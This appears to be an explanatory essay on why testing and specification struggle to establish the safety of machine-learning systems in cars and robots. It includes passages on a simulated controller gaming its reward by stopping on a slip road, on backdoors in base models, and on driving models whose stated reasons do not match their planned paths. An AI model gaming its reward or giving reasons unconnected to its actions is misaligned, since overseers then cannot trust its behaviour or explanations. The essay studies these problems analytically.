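The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favours x = 3 over x = 7. Training has a similar ambiguity on a much larger scale. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave very differently in use, but their test scores give engineers no reason to prefer one.

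Suppose that a carmaker has trained two pedestrian detectors, A and B, and tests both on the same 10,000 images. Twenty of the images show wheelchair users at dusk. The numbers are invented:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 10,000 images | 50 (0.5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Errors in the 20 images of wheelchair users at dusk | 20 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Errors in the other 9,980 images | 30 (0.3%) | 50 (0.5%) |

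Detector A may rely on the shape of walking legs, and detector B on heads and shoulders. Both methods work for nearly everyone in the training images, so training did not favour either. Both detectors score 99.5% overall.

A car's camera takes many pictures a second, so if B misses a pedestrian in one frame because of a stray reflection, it will probably find the same person in the next. A keeps missing the wheelchair user in frame after frame, which could be fatal. If the test set had not included the 20 dusk images, A would have made 30 errors and B 50, and the carmaker would have had good statistical grounds for choosing A, the more dangerous detector.

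D'Amour and colleagues found differences of this kind in models designed for real use. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random numbers that set some of their parameters at the start of the final round of training. Accuracy varied more between models on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test, and a statistical check suggested that the smaller number of new pictures did not explain this. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier 50 times. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 50 runs was only 0.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones.

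Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did predict cancer in those pictures, so any model that did well on them would probably use it, and a second model would have the same defect. With underspecification, a second model may have a different defect or none, and a manufacturer that trains only one model cannot tell which defect, if any, it has.

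A manufacturer's choice among apparently equal models could change a patient's diagnosis. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on medical images such as X-rays and ultrasound scans. Within each group of 50, the models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, the researchers could statistically distinguish only two models from the best in their group. Yet the share of images for which at least one model in a group gave a different prediction from the others ranged from 1.2% for blood cell images to 50% for breast ultrasound images.

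Lockfisch and colleagues also found that a partial remedy is to run several models and refer the case to a doctor when they disagree. A carmaker could similarly run detectors A and B over ordinary road video and look at the frames where only one reports a pedestrian. Its engineers would not need to have thought of wheelchairs beforehand. The more theoretical *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest test that can decide between two models that fit the same data. But these methods depend on disagreement between models. Lockfisch and colleagues found some images that every model in a group got wrong, and comparing the models would not expose those errors.

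### A reward that leaves something out

Engineers often have no examples of correct output to train a controller on, because nobody knows the best sequence of steering or motor commands. They can use reinforcement learning instead. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called a reward after each one. The training program then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The designers specify what to reward but not how the controller should achieve it.

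*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulated motorway where cars join from a slip road. A trained controller drives some of the cars, and the others behave like human drivers. The researchers wanted short journeys for everyone, but they rewarded the controller for the average speed of all the cars, which seems like nearly the same goal. The controller learned to stop its car on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway kept moving fast because nobody merged into it, while the cars on the slip road waited indefinitely.

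As an invented example, suppose a controller drives one car and is rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. There are 18 cars on the motorway doing 100 km/h and two on the slip road, with the controlled car in front. If both merge, all 20 cars slow to 80 km/h. If the controlled car stops, it also holds up the car behind, and the average is (18 × 100 + 2 × 0)/20 = 90 km/h. The controller therefore gets a higher reward for blocking the slip road than for merging. A stationary car lowers the average by the same amount however long it waits, even though its journey time keeps growing. A reviewer who read only the words "maximise average speed" could easily have approved them.

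An imperfect reward does not always have such results. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings. In five cases, the controller did worse at what the researchers actually wanted. In another traffic example, setting the penalty for acceleration too low did no such harm. In four of the nine cases, behaviour changed suddenly as the researchers used larger models. This makes products harder to assess, because a small controller may behave well under a reward that a more capable one exploits.

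The simulator can also be at fault. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from training environments with gaps or bugs that a controller can exploit, although it accepts that the two overlap. An experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) imitates a motion sensor that goes wrong when a legged robot hits the ground hard. The researchers added a large bonus to the reward whenever a simulated robot moved fast and its contact forces passed a threshold. A controller trained with the bonus did worse at its real task than one trained without it.

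These demonstrations took place in simulators, and researchers built in the flaws on purpose. They show that the mechanism works but cannot show how often it affects products on sale. Adelard itself refers to "many anecdotal stories" of badly specified rewards. It advises that developers should have to justify the reward function as carefully as any other requirement, by showing that a controller can earn the highest reward only if it meets all the requirements.

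### General-purpose models in robots and vehicles

Until recently, most robots that used machine learning had a separate model for each narrow task. Developers now also build vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) explains that these models generate movements much as a chatbot generates text, by predicting the next item in a sequence. Developers often start with a general model that another company trained on text and pictures, then train it further on recordings of robots or cars.

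This makes it still harder to trace behaviour to its source. The product's maker may not know what data went into the original model, and Adelard warns that such a model may contain backdoors, which make it misbehave in particular circumstances. The range of possible inputs also grows, since an operator can type any sentence instead of choosing from a list of commands.

A robot that accepts instructions does not necessarily use them. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that control a simulated robot arm. One, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of its tasks under standard conditions, but only 59.7% when the researchers changed the camera's viewpoint and 37.2% when the arm started in a different position. Rewording the instructions had surprisingly little effect, so the researchers removed them, and on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without them.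 When the instructions instead named a different target, such as the tomato sauce beside the original tin of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

Underspecification is a likely explanation. If a certain arrangement of objects always goes with the same task in training, a model can succeed by reading the instruction or by recognising the scene, and the standard test does not distinguish between the two. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds experimental evidence for this. It replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and a version of a model called π0 still succeeded 96.2% of the time on tasks that differ in the object to pick up. On tasks where the same scene can go with ten different goals, it succeeded only 5.4% of the time. Nobody had asked for a model that ignores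 instructions, and high scores on the standard test had hidden this behaviour.

Newer models cope better with altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports one that scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the 10,030 altered versions in LIBERO-Plus, without extra training for them. But large differences between models remain. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 93,800 simulated attempts, with 22 kinds of disturbance such as blurred images, delayed commands and extra text. The disturbances lowered success rates from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models that both scored 95% without disturbance scored 57.4% and 49.7% with it.

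The individual weaknesses were more extreme. When Chen and colleagues added distracting text to the instructions, two models failed almost every time, even at the mildest setting, while the other five kept between about 60% and 73% of their normal success rate. A factory that bought one of those two would have seen a score of 92.5% or 95% without disturbances, and no warning that an irrelevant sentence could stop the robot from working. The overall figures do not predict failure rates in a real factory, because the researchers chose the disturbances and weighted each kind equally.

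Driving models of this type also write out reasons for what they do, such as "slow down for the pedestrian". If these reasons were reliable, they would give reviewers back some of the traceability that training takes away. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models. They stopped each model after it had written its reason, changed the text, and let it go on to plan a path. "Stop to yield to the pedestrian", for example, might become a statement that the road is clear. Since any change of wording can disturb a model a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

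effect of meaning = change in path after a reversed reason − change in path after a paraphrase

The effect was small compared with that of blanking out the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, because a car with no view of the road has lost nearly everything it needs. Still, a model that plans to stop because of its written reason ought to change its plan substantially when that reason is removed. The weak connection offers some safety, because a mistaken reason will not necessarily steer the car into danger, but it also means that an investigator cannot treat the written reason as the cause of what the car did.

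A driving model's planned path can contradict its written reasoning. In one example, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) slightly altered the text that described a stationary car's recent movements to the models. The models still wrote that the light was red and the car should wait, but they planned a path that moved the car.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in traffic, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly. Most of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 46%, and four models did worse than that. Models that answered well were no better at predicting the car's path. With so few models, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate connection, but the result does not support the idea that a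 good explanation is a sign of good driving. Participants in a US workshop reported in *Science of Safe AI* (2025) argued that a model that gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. That would be a demanding standard for regulators, who have no dependable way to find out a model's reasons.

### Is AI really the source of the difficulty?

Koopman sums up the case for treating AI as different with the phrase "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The "Vee" is a diagram of conventional development, with requirements down one side and the matching tests up the other. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN, reply that other things break it too. They argue that much of the difficulty comes from open surroundings, which are too varied for developers to foresee every situation.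 Any automated vehicle faces that problem, whether or not it uses machine learning.

Nolte and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who steps out from between two parked cars. If the developers never specified that a parked car can hide a person, the vehicle may approach too fast to stop. A programmer working from that specification would miss the danger, and so would a team using it to choose training images. Nolte and colleagues therefore want developers to analyse hazards in the vehicle's behaviour before considering which technology will produce it. They accept that some problems are specific to AI, including opaque models, large changes in output after small changes in input, and gaps in training data, but argue that standards and research separate "AI" problems from ordinary ones too sharply.

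Bloomfield and Rushby give the strongest reply, arguing that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a system that must almost never fail. Engineers must also understand almost completely how the system works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. On this view, it is hard to write a safe specification for a system that operates in an open environment, and machine learning prevents engineers from showing that the system meets even a good specification.

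Suppose a team notices that its driving software does not account for pedestrians hidden from view. In conventional software, a programmer can add a rule to slow down beside any gap large enough to hide a person, and a reviewer can read the rule and check which other functions it affects. With a learned driving model, the team adds images of hidden pedestrians to the training data and trains the model again. The new model may pass more tests, but nobody can point to the part that slows the car, or show by inspection that the model still behaves as before in all other situations.

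The behaviour of D'Amour's retina models is also hard to explain by the variety of the world alone. All ten were trained on the same data with the same code, and all were given images from the same unfamiliar camera. The variety of the world explains why they encountered a new camera, but they responded to it differently because of random numbers used at the start of training. Two copies of conventional software built from the same code will normally respond to a new input in the same way.

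Nolte and colleagues explain other failures better. The cruise control systems that amplified a slowdown from car to car did not need machine learning to do so. The queue for Waymo's remote assistants would have formed in the same way if programmers had written all the cars' software by hand. A regulator that looked only at learned components would have missed both problems. Opaque components are also not entirely new. Bloomfield and Rushby compare their approach to older methods for using bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems, where engineers surround the doubtful software with simpler checks.

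Neither paper measures how many failures each cause produces, and the causes may be impossible to separate in a single accident. The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest, but they lead to different priorities. Nolte and colleagues would put more effort into analysing the road and the behaviour a vehicle needs there, whether or not it uses AI. Bloomfield and Rushby would limit how much the safety of the whole product depends on its learned parts. They concede that this is difficult for a self-driving car, because a device that checks whether the car is about to hit something usually needs machine learning to detect objects.

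## Why can testing before approval not find every dangerous behaviour?

When engineers cannot tell by inspection how a learned component will behave, they have to rely more heavily on testing. Tests are good at exposing frequent failures. But the failures that matter most in a safety-critical product are supposed to be very rare, and showing that they are rare enough takes an enormous number of trials without a failure.

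### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital tries a new diagnostic device on 300 patients and it harms none of them. The true rate of harm may still be well above zero. If the device harmed one patient in 100 on average, the chance that it would harm none of the 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

More generally, if an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

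(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without an event, they can rule out rates above 3/n, in the sense that any higher rate would produce at least one event at least 95% of the time.

The rule applies to road deaths if each mile counts as a trial. The US rate in 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). To show that its cars kill no more often, a company would have to drive them 3/0.000000011 miles, or about 270 million, without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, made this calculation well known. It used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years.

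Even that is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles. A car twice as safe as the average driver would still have about a 77% chance of at least one death in 270 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit. More common harms are much easier to test for. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate.

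ISO 21448, the standard on hazards caused by the limits of a design, contains the same formula. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that might brake for no reason. If the car does so once before it has covered the required distance, it fails. The developers may then have to modify the system and start a new test. They cannot just extend the failed test until the system passes, because a team that does this every time will pass unsafe systems more than 5% of the time.

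In 1993, long before there were driverless taxis, Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing could not establish the reliability that people demand of the most critical software. For the usual target of less than one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that some targets will remain out of reach, but that assessors can achieve more by combining test results with other evidence, such as proof that a simple backup system works.

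### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test. If engineers update the software after 200 million miles, those miles are evidence about the earlier version. An assessor could discard them or count them as if the software had not changed, but neither option is satisfactory.

In an example from Zhao, Salako and colleagues, an assessor starts out 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because it has a well-tested backup system. The assessor wants to be 95% confident (odds of 19 to 1) that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. To be cautious, the assessor assumes that if the car is not 100 times safer, it is only just worse than a human driver, since that kind of unsafe car is the hardest to detect. On that assumption, 69 million miles without a death would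 roughly double the odds, to the required 19 to 1.

The company then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one, all 69 million miles carry over and no more testing is necessary. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million.

Small doubts greatly increase the testing needed because the old version's miles cannot reduce them. A longer record for the old version, however good, does not rule out that the new one is dangerous. The figure of 170 million is higher than the 69 million for the first version because the assessor's original 90% confidence was about the old version, and it supports the new one only as far as the assessor trusts the comparison.

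When a system's surroundings change, an assessor can sometimes measure whether conditions have become easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive through the summer, when the share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter situations could replace only about 120 summer ones. Software updates, which the paper leaves to future work, are harder to judge, particularly for a learned component, because retraining can change its response to any input.

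"No worse" also refers to the overall rate of failure. An assessor who assumed that the August 2025 release that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses was no worse overall than the version before it might have been right, but the release's own record could not have shown whether this was true. Cars running it covered roughly 16 million miles in its two months of wide use, at some two million miles a week. If nobody had died in that time, the rule of three would have ruled out only rates above 19 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the national figure.

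Old records may also lack the detail that a new assessment needs. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either lets a car carry out its plan or intervenes. In one made-up log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the company had recorded only "four failures", a later assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even assessors who try to read such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

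### A thousand rare situations

A test fleet also has to come across a dangerous situation before anyone can see how the car handles it. If a situation occurs with probability q in each mile, the chance of not meeting it in t miles is (1 − q)ᵗ, or about e^(−qt). Suppose that there are 1,000 such situations, each equally rare and independent of the others:

| How often each situation occurs | Unseen after 1 million miles | Unseen after 5 million miles | Unseen after 100 million miles |
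|---|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | 368 | 7 | 0 |
| Once per 100 million miles | 990 | 951 | 368 |

Testing works in the first row, because a company that drives five million miles will meet nearly every situation on the list. In the second row, driving the same distance leaves 951 of the 1,000 situations unseen. The company would need to drive about 70 million miles to meet half of the 1,000 and about 300 million to meet 95%.

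Each situation in the second row is very rare, but together they are common. After a million test miles, the cars will still meet a new situation about once every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will therefore meet about 20 new situations a week. The cars may handle nearly all of them well, but nobody will have checked this beforehand.

Testing a car in a situation once may not reveal a fault, because the car may handle that situation correctly most of the time, as Waymo's cars did with school buses. Real situations also vary in frequency, and no list of them can be complete, so testers cannot count the ones they have missed.

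Faults in ordinary software follow a similar pattern. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) cites a study of large IBM systems in which Edward Adams found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Such a fault hardly matters on a single machine, but in a fleet of 3,000 vehicles running the same software around the clock, it would cause a failure about every 20 months. A hundred such faults would together cause one about every six days.

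### Choosing the tests

Developers can create rare situations on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur. They might divide driving into categories, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and vary the speeds, distances and light within each. The industry generally prefers this scenario-based testing to driving hundreds of millions of miles.

Whether it finds more faults depends on where the faults are. Suppose that a developer has 100 categories and can afford 10,000 tests. The car has one flaw, which makes it fail in 2% of the situations in a single category. The developer can run 100 tests in every category, or draw all 10,000 at random from normal driving:

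| Share of real driving in the flawed category | Chance that 100 tests per category miss the flaw | Chance that 10,000 random tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 82% |
| 10% | 13% | Almost zero |

Scenario-based testing is much better at finding the flaw when it is in a rare category, and random driving is better when it is in a common one. These figures are invented, but Zhao and colleagues prove in general that neither method is always better. The flaws that random driving finds also tend to be those that would have caused the most trouble on the road. If nobody thought to include the flawed category, no number of tests in the other 99 will reveal the flaw.

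Scenario-based testing also has no natural stopping point. Developers define the scenario categories themselves, so their coverage score depends on how they divide them. Splitting "wet road" into "damp" and "flooded", for example, would change the score. Even complete coverage is not enough to calculate the remaining risk. An assessor also needs to know how often the car fails in each category and how often each category occurs in real driving. Those frequencies change as cities build and dig up roads.

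Language models can now help write test scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) describes a system for testing autonomous robots that runs on a laptop. One model proposes a layout of obstacles, and a second criticises it. A simulator then runs the improved version, and the results guide the next proposal. This is useful because hazards often depend on combinations of obstacles. One obstacle may be harmless unless two others stand in particular spots, and people cannot list all such arrangements by hand. Hodge and colleagues report that their system found more edge cases and hazards than the methods they compared it with.

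Even a better search covers only the conditions its designers chose to vary. For example, a test generator that sent one robotaxi at a time to thousands of junctions with dark traffic lights would not have produced the queue for remote assistance that formed during the San Francisco blackout.

Developers can also try to reduce the number of test miles by splitting a rare event into two more common ones. An emergency braking system brakes unnecessarily only if its software wrongly predicts a collision and then decides to brake. Suppose a false prediction occurs every 1,000 miles and one in 10,000 of them leads to braking. Unnecessary braking then happens once in ten million miles, and by the rule of three it would take 30 million miles to show that it happens no more often than that. A few thousand miles are enough to estimate roughly how often false predictions occur. But showing that only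 one in 10,000 leads to braking takes 30,000 false predictions, which again takes 30 million miles to collect. The method reduces driving only if recordings from earlier cars can supply the false predictions, and the developer then has to show that the new car would make the same kind of false predictions.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing road testing, including this one. They found shortcomings in every method and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads, though they describe their ratings as subjective. The study is more persuasive because its funder, part of the supplier Continental, would benefit from cheaper testing.

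### Can simulated miles replace real ones?

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper. The value of the simulated miles depends on whether the simulated car fails as often as the real one would, and in the same situations. If it did, 10 billion miles would be enough to answer most of the questions in this section, at least for a single version of the software.

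In their later paper on scenarios, Zhao and colleagues propose a way to check the first of these and illustrate it with invented numbers. A car goes through 500 situations on the road and has 17 near misses, or 3.4%. In 2,000 comparable simulated situations it has 45, or 2.25%. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. The developers then improve the simulator, which now produces near misses in 2.9% of situations and passes the check.

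They then run 50,000 simulated situations and obtain a rate of 2.83%, with a margin of error from about 2.7% to 3.0%. This estimate is precise only for the simulator. The 500 real situations are compatible with a rate on the road anywhere from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and running more simulations will not narrow that range.

The check also becomes weaker as events become rarer. If a car fails once in a million situations, 500 road tests will almost certainly contain no failures, and so will 500 simulated ones. The results will match even if the simulator leaves out the cause of the failure. Simulation is therefore easiest to validate for events that are common enough to study on the road. Zhao and colleagues add that a simulator can produce the right number of failures but the wrong ones. They say that for rare events, assessors also need evidence of the simulator's quality, such as how accurately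 it models tyres and sensors.

Simulation is still very useful for finding faults. A failure in a simulator gives engineers something definite to investigate, and if it turns out to be unrealistic, they have lost only some time. Simulation is also good for studying known dangers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to react. These results are good evidence about the mistakes people make, but a collection of human crashes cannot include a kind of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

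### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification uses a program to try to prove that a property holds for every input in some range, rather than testing a sample of inputs. For example, the program might try to prove that a collision-avoidance system never tells a pilot to turn towards a nearby aircraft. If the proof succeeds, there are no exceptions within that range, however rare.

A neural network can have too many internal states to check one by one. Many networks consist of units that output zero when off and a weighted sum of their inputs when on. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a simple linear formula that a computer can check easily. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification programs can rule out most of these without examining them individually, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially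 with the number of units.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, review what this means for aviation. One early program, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the size of the network. A later comparison of tools for the same task found none that was both complete (always able to reach an answer) and able to handle large networks.

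Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center take a different approach to a collision-avoidance system that starts as a huge table of the best advice for each combination of positions and headings. The full table is too big for current flight computers, so engineers train a small neural network to imitate it. The researchers run the network on every entry of a simplified table and store the correct advice in an extra table wherever the network gets it wrong, so that the two together give the right advice for every entry. In the best designs, the network alone reproduced at least 97% of the entries, so the extra table was small. For the horizontal version of the system, the network and extra table together take up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

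This guarantee is real but narrow. It covers only the points in the table, not the values between them, and the horizontal version assumes both aircraft fly at a fixed speed. The tables for the real system are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones. Above all, the method requires a complete list of right answers. Nobody has such a list for recognising pedestrians, and nobody could check one. Even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions.

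For a camera system, engineers can try to prove more modest properties, such as that slightly brightening a particular picture will not make the model miss the pedestrian in it. Such a proof applies only to pictures close to that one. It also covers only the property that people chose to check. If they forgot to require that stopping for a bus's stop arm takes priority over clearing the road, a program could prove that the car meets every written requirement, and the car would still drive past the bus.

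### A good average and a hidden danger

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for a serious comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. That is 82% fewer, or about 840 injury crashes avoided. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. Waymo adjusts the human figure for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. The comparison excludes freeways.

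A company's own figures call for some caution, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The rate of these police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. The institute could not make the same comparison for other robotaxi companies because they do not publish their mileage.

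The total of 271 million miles is almost exactly what the rule of three requires for road deaths. The mileage alone does not show that Waymo has passed that test, which would require no deaths and one unchanged version of the software. At the national rate, only about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and Waymo considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its figures also pool every software release. The company correctly explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, but pooling them can hide a bad release among good ones.

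Suppose a new release introduces a behaviour that causes one injury crash every ten million miles. The fleet's rate rises from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, which is still 80% below the human rate. Over the 16 million miles of a release like the one in August 2025, the fleet would be expected to have about 11 injury crashes anyway, and the new behaviour would add one or two. Nobody could distinguish that increase from chance by looking at the total. The school bus incidents were even harder to detect in crash data, because Waymo knew of no collisions among them. A crash rate also leaves out harm without a crash, such as the 40-minute delay to an ambulance during the blackout.

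Breaking the average down by type of crash helps a little. Waymo's cars were involved in 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes that caused injury. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault, so they do not prove that the cars brake badly, but analysts can use them to decide where to look. Each category contains fewer crashes than the total, and analysts can only use categories they have already thought of. The table has none for driving past a school bus.

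The average still matters, partly because the 0.67 already includes any injury crashes caused by weaknesses that nobody has identified. Scenario-based tests cannot provide that kind of evidence, since they cover only the situations that somebody chose. The average also helps in judging what to do about a newly discovered fault. The published rates imply that human drivers would have had about 50 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over the 16 million miles driven on the faulty release. That is a strong argument against withdrawing the whole fleet over the school bus incidents, but a much weaker one against the Austin school district's narrower request for a pause at school travel times.

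None of this evidence existed when the first driverless cars went into service. Waymo collected it by carrying passengers on public streets, so a regulator that had required it before approval would have prevented the company from collecting it.

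## Can engineers keep unforeseen behaviour within safe limits?

Engineers can limit the harm a product can cause even when they cannot predict everything it will do. They can search the design for dangerous interactions, add simpler equipment that overrides the AI component, and restrict the product to conditions it handles well. Engineers do not need a full list of the product's possible behaviour to use these methods, but they do need a definition of what counts as dangerous and a way to detect it in time.

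### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

Older methods of hazard analysis focus on failures. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out the consequences for the whole system. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and trace it back to combinations of component failures. Suppose an aircraft cannot stop if brakes A and B both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 landings. If the failures are independent, the tree gives a rate of one in a million landings. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes fault trees as especially effective for systems that consist mainly of hardware.

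The sum works because worn metal and leaking valves fail more or less at random, at rates that engineers can measure. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that software and people do not fail in this way, and that some accidents happen when nothing has failed. In one of their examples, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferry's motion set off the device, and nobody could drive the cars ashore until tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as designed, so a list of the ways it could fail would not have included this problem.

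Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, puts managers and human operators in this diagram as well as computers and machinery. Next, the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas do this for the brake command that an airliner's automatic braking system gives after landing:

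| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the brake command |
|---|---|
| Not given | The aircraft lands with automatic braking switched on, but no command comes |
| Given | The command comes during take-off, or brakes one side harder than the other |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The command comes too many seconds after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

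A command can be safe in some circumstances and dangerous in others. The system is designed to brake the aircraft, but braking late in a take-off can leave it too slow to fly and too fast to stop on the remaining runway.

The analysts then look for causes. A brake command may be missing, for example, because the computer has not detected the landing. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a similar problem in its thrust reversers, which slow it down after touchdown. To stop pilots from using them in the air, the software checked for weight on the wheels and for wheel rotation. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water instead of turning normally, so the pilots could not activate the reversers and the aircraft ran off the end. Finally, the analysts turn their findings into requirements, such as a way to detect a landing on a flooded runway.

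Engineers applying the same method to Waymo's cars would identify "drive on" as unsafe while a school bus has its stop arm out. Their list of possible causes should then include both a wrong answer from a remote assistant and the rule about clearing the way, although this is easier to see after the incidents than before.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA, so their claim needs support from others. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who used STPA on a system that monitors drug prescriptions and on face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast X-rays. The resulting safeguards can include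 time limits and confirmation steps that engineers can test.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the four categories in the table provably cover every way in which a command can be unsafe. But people still have to think of the circumstances, such as a take-off or a stop arm, and they can miss some. Burton and McDermid say that any such analysis can reveal only what its model of the system includes, and that current uses of STPA leave out much of the interaction between a product, its maker's management and its regulator. *RL-STPA* (2026) finds that analysts must also reinterpret the method's steps when a trained model gives the commands. They may be able to say which commands would be dangerous but not when the model will give them.

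### A monitor that can override the AI

Engineers can also check for dangerous commands while the product is running. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, contrasts this approach, runtime verification, with attempts to prove everything in advance. It relies on a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks an AI component during operation and overrides it when a limit is reached. The usual arrangement has three steps:

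1. The AI component proposes an action.
2. The monitor, which engineers have written and verified by conventional methods, checks whether the action would keep the system inside a safe envelope, a set of conditions from which it can still avoid harm.
3. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, a fallback takes over, for example by applying the brakes.

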